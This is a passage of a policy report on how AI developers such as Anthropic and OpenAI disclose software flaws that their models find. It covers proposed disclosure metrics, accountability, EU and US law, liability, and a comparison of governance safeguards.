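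Unlike Anthropic, Google named affected products early in a Project Zero trial, so users could see that a report existed and whether the vendor was late, without needing a hash. But the PHP case showed that a product's name can be enough for someone with a frontier model to find the flaw. Anthropic's ledger hides the name until the window closes, which is safer but leaves users unable to tell whether their software is affected.

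Maintainers' public records are often the best check because the developer does not control them. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg quotes the subject line of Anthropic's November email, "45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Because curl filed the reports publicly, VulnCheck could follow the verdicts within days. On 9 November, it counted 34 published reports. Curl had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided 19 were not vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Stenberg's total of confirmed vulnerabilities for the full batch was five, so either curl reclassified one or VulnCheck miscounted. Few projects have time to document their decisions this thoroughly.

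### Five measures to ask for

An AI developer could publish the following figures every quarter without revealing any unfixed flaw. They would show more about how well it handles disclosure than the total number of flaws found would.

- **Median days from discovery to report:** the median of (report date − discovery date) for all flaws confirmed in the quarter. Flaws that are still unreported should count with their wait so far. Otherwise, a developer could look fast by never reporting its oldest findings.
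- **Share of reports fixed within the window:** reports fixed by their deadline ÷ all reports whose deadline has passed. Project Zero's figure for its first decade or so was 1,629 ÷ 1,927, or 85%. Anthropic's published totals do not allow this calculation, because they mix old reports with new ones.
- **Age of the oldest unreported confirmed flaw:** today's date − the earliest confirmation date among real, previously unknown flaws that the maintainer has not been told about. A median can hide one dangerous flaw that has waited a year.
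- **Duplicate rate:** duplicate reports ÷ all reports sent. The developer should separate its own repeats from flaws that someone else reported first, since the second group also measures rediscovery. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its 7,349 ledger entries, or 23%, as its own repeats by November, though it may not have sent all of them.
- **Share of access requests refused:** refusals ÷ (approvals + refusals), with undecided requests listed separately. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish this for its restricted models.

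## Legal authority, accountability and public oversight

Even if AI developers published all five of these figures, nobody could make them act on the results. A maintainer might learn that Anthropic had held a confirmed flaw for a year without reporting it, but no US or EU law sets a deadline for a company to report a flaw it finds in someone else's product, and no regulator reviews the deadlines that companies set. Anthropic and OpenAI can set the terms of disclosure because they own the models, open-source licences let anyone study the code, and the law generally lets finders publish what they find.

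### Legitimacy and accountability

A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when they would have preferred a different one. They may have reason to accept it because they consented to it, because the procedure was fair, with known rules that apply to everyone and a chance for them to make their case, or because the results are good enough. Good results are largely why passengers accept instructions from air traffic controllers they did not choose.

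Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Anthropic's dashboard makes the company more transparent, but under this definition the company is accountable only if some forum can demand answers and penalise inadequate ones.

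| Decision by an AI developer | Consent | Fair procedure | Results | Forum that can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a 30-day deadline | None from most maintainers | A published rule with possible extensions, but no appeal | Unknown, as the rule starts in January 2027 | None |
| Refusing access to a model | Applicants accept the developer's terms | Published criteria in some schemes, but no independent review | Hard to judge without figures on refusals | None that an applicant can turn to |
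| Withholding a finding | None, as the maintainer may not know | No fixed limit on how long the developer may wait | Good if it spares an overloaded maintainer, bad if an attacker finds the flaw first | None |

Consent is strongest in programmes that maintainers choose to join, such as Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner. The companies can also cite their results, since users of repaired software are safer whether or not anyone authorised the search for flaws. But good overall results do not justify a particular decision to the people it harms. For example, a hospital has nobody to appeal to if attackers break in through a flaw that Anthropic published on day 30.

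Procedure would be the easiest part to improve. Anthropic promises to explain its reasons when it adjusts a deadline in unusual circumstances, which is a small part of what Bovens describes. But it mentioned no consultation when it announced its new deadlines. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the European Commission to consult when it prepares measures under the Act, and to consider the views of groups including the open-source community.

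Journalists, maintainers and companies such as VulnCheck can question an AI developer and judge its answers, but they can only damage its reputation. The US government has stronger powers. In June 2026 it used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises the government for relying on ad hoc powers not designed for frontier AI, with "no due process for the affected company", and Anthropic had no formal chance to explain itself before the suspension.

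### What EU law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to tell a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA about flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on these duties, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

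An AI developer that finds a flaw in another company's product has no such duty, because it is not the manufacturer. It may voluntarily report the flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA. Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase the developer's liability, which removes one reason to stay silent.

A message from an AI developer can still trigger the manufacturer's reporting deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the deadlines start in the same way whether the manufacturer hears from a customer, a distributor or the press. Suppose Anthropic discovers that attackers are using a flaw in a router and tells the manufacturer at noon on Monday. The manufacturer must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. Anthropic would not have broken the Act by waiting a week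 before telling anyone.

The Act also defines active exploitation, the term that caused trouble in the PHP embargo. The definition requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts would not qualify, so the definition supports the PHP team's interpretation over Chainguard's.

Another duty will affect AI developers more directly. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives December 2027 as the start of the full product rules. From then, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its own product must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. Anthropic probably counts as a manufacturer because it distributes Claude Code, a program that customers install. If so, it will be legally required to tell the maintainer when its models find a flaw in an open-source library inside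 Claude Code. The Act does not set a number of days for doing this.

The same duty will apply to many members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's terms do not appear to require members to tell maintainers about flaws, but from December 2027 a member such as Microsoft will have to do so for any flaw it identifies in a library it ships in its EU products. The duty does not cover libraries that a company searches for flaws but does not build into a product.

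### Permission to search for flaws

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. An AI developer does not need anyone else's permission to download an open-source library and attack a copy on its own servers, so the law hardly restricts the searches behind most of Anthropic's reports. It matters much more when someone tests a live website or another company's online service. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but the policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors.

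The law is less clear about testing commercial software on a researcher's own machine. The licence may forbid reverse engineering, and US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with an exemption for good-faith security research. Anthropic avoids most of this uncertainty by searching closed-source software only when it has authorisation. OpenAI's policy covers commercial software, including products it uses itself, but does not state the same condition.

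OpenAI's idea of a permanent system that patches vulnerable servers across the internet would face a much bigger legal obstacle, because it would have to enter strangers' computers. In 2021, the FBI obtained a court's permission before it removed hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers without first asking the owners, and even then it did not patch the servers.

The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 75*, acknowledges that security researchers could face criminal or civil liability in some EU member states. It encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but does not require them to. The Slovak legal scholars Rampášek and Mesarčík conclude that EU law has no coherent framework for protecting security researchers, particularly those outside formal institutions. An AI developer with a legal department can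 handle this uncertainty better than an independent researcher can, so unclear law may leave more of the work of finding and reporting vulnerabilities to large companies.

### Authority over CVE numbers

The organisations that issue CVE numbers are more accountable for their decisions than AI developers are for their disclosure deadlines. The CVE programme hears appeals against those decisions and can withdraw an organisation's authority to issue numbers. A maintainer who considers Anthropic's deadline unreasonable can only ask Anthropic to change it.

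A body's authority to issue a CVE number does not let it decide when a finder may publish the flaw. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) treats the private report, the public advisory, the reservation of a CVE number and the publication of the record as separate events. Under its proposal, the numbering authority keeps control of the number and record even if an AI system found the flaw. An AI developer can therefore publish its own account of a flaw in curl, but it cannot write the curl project's official CVE record.

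### US bills and state laws

Congress has not passed a law on how AI developers should handle flaws in other people's software. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, addressed part of the problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, it would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to give eligible maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models for security work. It would also have let CISA pay those maintainers to write patches and arrange security audits.

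The draft would also have required large AI developers to hire government-licensed auditors to check how they managed catastrophic risks from their own models. The auditors would not necessarily have examined whether the developers reported flaws in other people's software on time.

According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the core of the draft, which concerned oversight of frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The draft's provision on access for maintainers was in a separate part on cybersecurity.

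By 4 December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they do not appear to set rules for disclosing flaws in other people's software. The SAFE AI Act would also make AI developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could apply if an AI agent broke into a real company's network while looking for flaws, but probably not if Anthropic's staff deliberately published an unfixed flaw on schedule.

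California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their main subjects. Like the federal bills, these laws mainly concern the risks of a company's own models.

### Who is liable for a held or leaked flaw

No court appears to have decided who must compensate the victims when an attacker uses a flaw that an AI developer was keeping private. The attacker has committed a crime, but victims can rarely identify attackers or recover money from them. Existing law suggests the following answers, which vary between countries and US states.

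| What happens | Who might have to pay | Main obstacle for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a flaw that an AI developer has confirmed but not reported | The product's manufacturer, and probably not the AI developer | US law generally imposes no duty to warn strangers of a danger one did not create |
| Thieves steal an AI developer's list of unfixed flaws | The AI developer, if it protected the list carelessly | Proving that the attacker learned of the flaw from the stolen list |
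| A member of an embargo leaks the secret | The member, if it signed a confidentiality agreement | The victim is not a party to the agreement, and many embargoes rely on informal promises |
| An AI developer publishes an unfixed flaw at its deadline | Probably nobody | US free-speech law strongly protects accurate information |

Victims would have their best case against an AI developer if someone stole its list of software flaws, because the company created part of the danger by collecting so many flaws in one place. But the case becomes harder to prove the more often people find the same flaws independently, because the developer could argue that the attacker may have found the flaw with another AI model.

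In the EU, victims will have a clearer claim against manufacturers. Member states must apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026 to products that enter the market after that date. The rules treat software as a product and cover injury, damaged property and lost data. They exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's faulty library into a product, the company may have to pay for the harm, but neither the volunteer nor the AI developer that found the flaw would normally be liable. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use these rules to recover its own losses.

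No lawsuit over the PHP leaks appears to be public. The most likely penalty for an organisation that breaks an embargo is that maintainers leave it out of the next one. If PHP's team did this to Chainguard, Chainguard's users would wait longer for their next critical fix, although they had no part in the decision to publish early.

### Four views on who should decide

The Internet Governance Project would leave the work largely to AI developers, their partners and the organisations that run the software. It cites the poor record of Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government system for exchanging technical signs of cyberattacks. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the system's public collection. Glasswing's members, by contrast, could repair their own code.

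Glasswing's success is weaker evidence of how AI developers will treat people outside the programme. Mozilla has good reason to repair Firefox quickly, but an AI developer has much less reason to give a volunteer enough time for repairs or to warn a company that will never be its customer. Aspen Digital's paper argues that public debate should determine the rules for early access, even if companies continue to run the schemes. Defenders of the private approach can reply that companies respond to criticism, as Anthropic did when it loosened Glasswing's rules on sharing. But regulators had pressed for that change, so the example also shows the value of outside pressure.

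Others would give more authority to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC. A coordinator sells no AI model and has no commercial reason to choose a short deadline. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, credits CERT/CC with detailed methods for coordinating many parties and describes Vultron, a formal protocol for such cases. Vultron tracks separately whether each vendor knows about a flaw, has a fix ready and has deployed it. It also records whether the flaw is public, whether an exploit is public and whether attacks have begun. Participants in an embargo could use those categories to agree in advance on what would justify an early release.

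The main difficulty with relying on a coordinator is capacity. CERT/CC already has too few analysts, and Anthropic alone was sending maintainers about 21 reports a day in 2026. But a coordinator would only need to handle the reports that maintainers had not responded to, which were 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 by 2 November. If each took an analyst one working day, about seven full-time analysts could handle them in a year. AI developers could pay for the analysts through a fixed fee per report, so that the coordinator would not depend on one company's goodwill.

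EU countries already have part of such a system. Each must designate a CSIRT that can act as an intermediary if a finder or manufacturer asks, and help negotiate when to publish the vulnerability. A coordinator would have more influence if AI developers agreed in advance to accept its decision on disputed publication dates, instead of publishing at their own deadlines, as Anthropic does.

Supporters of a public regulator want rules that companies cannot change or ignore. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter was about advanced AI in general, but its argument also applies to vulnerability disclosure, since companies that are transparent voluntarily choose what to show. A regulator that could demand records, hear complaints and impose fines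 would meet every element of Bovens's definition.

The strongest objection is that the government may misuse this power, as well as act slowly. Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to want flaws left unfixed, and the June export controls showed that political decisions can cut defenders off without warning. The doubts about Gold Eagle also suggest that a government programme may not work well.

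A regulator could inspect an AI developer's records on the company's premises and leave the repairs to maintainers, so it would not need its own store of unfixed flaws. LawAI wants legislation to replace the government's ad hoc powers, and Anthropic has also said that any power to block unsafe models should be part of a transparent and fair statutory process. A law could give companies the right to challenge an order and require the government to explain it.

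OpenAI's plan for critical flaws gives maintainers the final say over who receives early notice. Maintainers know the code, have to deal with any mistake in the fix, and can usually judge which distributors need time to prepare. This control also gives them a reason to cooperate, since they are less likely to trust a finder that takes decisions away from them.

Maintainers may delay too long, as PHP's maintainers did with a memory flaw they had suspected since 2024. Users also did not choose them to decide how much risk everyone should bear. A maintainer could therefore control the repair and early notice, while a neutral coordinator set a final disclosure date at the start. OpenAI's plan is less definite because the participants can reconsider the timetable.

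### Proposed safeguards

An AI developer could separate the staff who disclose flaws from those who sell security products. Sales staff would not see unfixed flaws or help set deadlines, so they could not time sales calls around upcoming announcements. US regulators imposed a similar separation on large investment banks in 2003, after analysts had praised companies whose business their banks wanted. The separation would have few drawbacks, though disclosure staff might lose help from colleagues who know how customers use the affected software. It would not stop a senior manager who oversees both groups from favouring a partner.

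If the developer published its access criteria, applicants would know what evidence they need. An appeals process would correct some mistakes, such as rejecting a legitimate security firm because a reviewer misunderstood who owns it. Appeals would require more staff, and detailed reasons for a refusal could help an impostor improve the next application. To limit that risk, the developer could give sensitive details only to the person hearing the appeal.

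An outside auditor could check for problems that public records do not reveal, such as how long confirmed flaws had been pending and whether the developer told partners about flaws sooner than it told their rivals. An audit would expose unfixed flaws to more people, although the developer could limit the risk by keeping the records on its own premises. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may also be reluctant to criticise it. To address this, the June draft in Congress would let the government revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence.

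Maintainers could have seats on a board that approves changes to disclosure rules. On such a board, they might have warned Anthropic that volunteers cannot meet a 30-day deadline during holidays or after a large batch of reports. Meetings would take time from people who are already overworked, and well-funded projects could easily dominate the board. AI developers could pay members for their time and reserve some seats for small projects. A board that could only give advice would improve the procedure but could not hold the company accountable.

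Rules on international notice would help hospitals and governments outside the United States prepare at the same time as American ones. But every extra recipient could leak the information. If one agency in each of the 27 EU countries had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%. An AI developer could reduce this risk by sending the agencies only the information they need, shortly before publication. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets a CSIRT delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional circumstances, if it tells ENISA why.

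AI developers could share information about an unfixed flaw with government agencies on the written condition that the agencies use it only for defence until a fix is available. Outsiders would struggle to detect a secret violation, and a private agreement would not let the developer refuse a lawful order. The condition would still give officials a clear rule and give the developer a reason to stop sharing if an agency broke it.

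The final safeguard is a plan for handing over the work if an AI developer closes, loses interest or cannot use its models. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is shutting down and can no longer comply must warn the authorities and, where possible, its users. No similar rule protects maintainers when a company that knows of flaws in their software shuts down. The company could leave an encrypted copy of its unreported findings with one coordinator and the key with another. If each coordinator had a 2% chance of a break-in during a year, independent of the other, the chance of break-ins at both would be 0.04%. The company would need to update the copy regularly, and the coordinators would need enough staff to send the reports.

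### Recording who authorised each step

Syed and Khan propose a more technical safeguard, in which software checks each disclosure before it goes ahead. A request succeeds only if seven conditions are all true:

Permit = I ∧ E ∧ V ∧ H ∧ B ∧ F ∧ C

The symbol ∧ means "and". Condition I requires eligible participants, E requires current evidence within the agreed scope, V requires suitable independent checks, and H requires human approval. B requires the request to match exactly what the person approved, including the recipients and text. F requires that nobody has withdrawn the approval, and C covers outside requirements, such as acceptance by the body that issues CVE numbers.

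Under such a system, Chainguard's permission to receive and test the PHP patch would not have included permission to publish it. If the PHP team had changed the patch or the list of recipients, it would have needed new approval. The system would record who had agreed to each step.

The prototype accepted all 25 valid requests in a test and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When Syed and Khan removed the requirement that checks come from separate organisations, it wrongly accepted 50. Because they wrote the test cases themselves, the results show that the software follows its rules but not that it would prevent leaks in practice. A person who already has a secret patch can publish it without using the software. The main benefit would be making it clear afterwards who was responsible.

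### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure up

This checklist uses what the two companies had published by early December 2026. They may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot check those or rely on them.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure staff separate from sales | **Absent.** The disclosure policy has no such rule. | **Partly met.** OpenAI restricts access to its disclosure mailing list but does not expressly exclude sales staff. |
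| Published access criteria with an appeal | **Partly met.** The Cyber Verification Program publishes criteria and allows new applications, but offers no independent appeal. | **Partly met.** OpenAI publishes criteria for Trusted Access, but its guide describes no appeal. |
| Outside audit | **Partly met.** Outside firms check findings, and anyone can examine the public ledger. Nobody outside appears to audit withheld findings or access decisions. | **Absent.** Trail of Bits reviews findings in a programme it helps run, but OpenAI publishes no audit of its disclosure decisions. |
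| Maintainer seats in governance | **Absent.** Anthropic discusses the pace of reports with projects but gives them no vote on its rules. | **Partly met.** Maintainers have the final say over early notice in OpenAI's plan, but no seat where OpenAI sets its general policy. |
| Notice across borders | **Partly met.** ENISA has joined Glasswing, but the disclosure policy does not promise notice to foreign authorities. | **Partly met.** OpenAI told international partners about the PHP flaws, but does not promise equal notice in future cases. |
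| Limits on government use before a fix | **Absent.** The disclosure policy sets none. | **Absent.** The policy allows reports to government bodies without restricting how they use them. |
| A plan for handing over the role | **Absent.** Anthropic may refer an unanswered report to a coordinator, but has no published plan for its whole stock of findings. | **Absent.** OpenAI has published no such plan. |

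Neither company fully provides any of the seven safeguards. OpenAI gives maintainers more control over individual cases than Anthropic does, but it reserves the right to depart from its own policy, so maintainers cannot count on keeping that control. Anthropic gives outsiders more information to check.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask those auditors to examine their disclosure records too, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.
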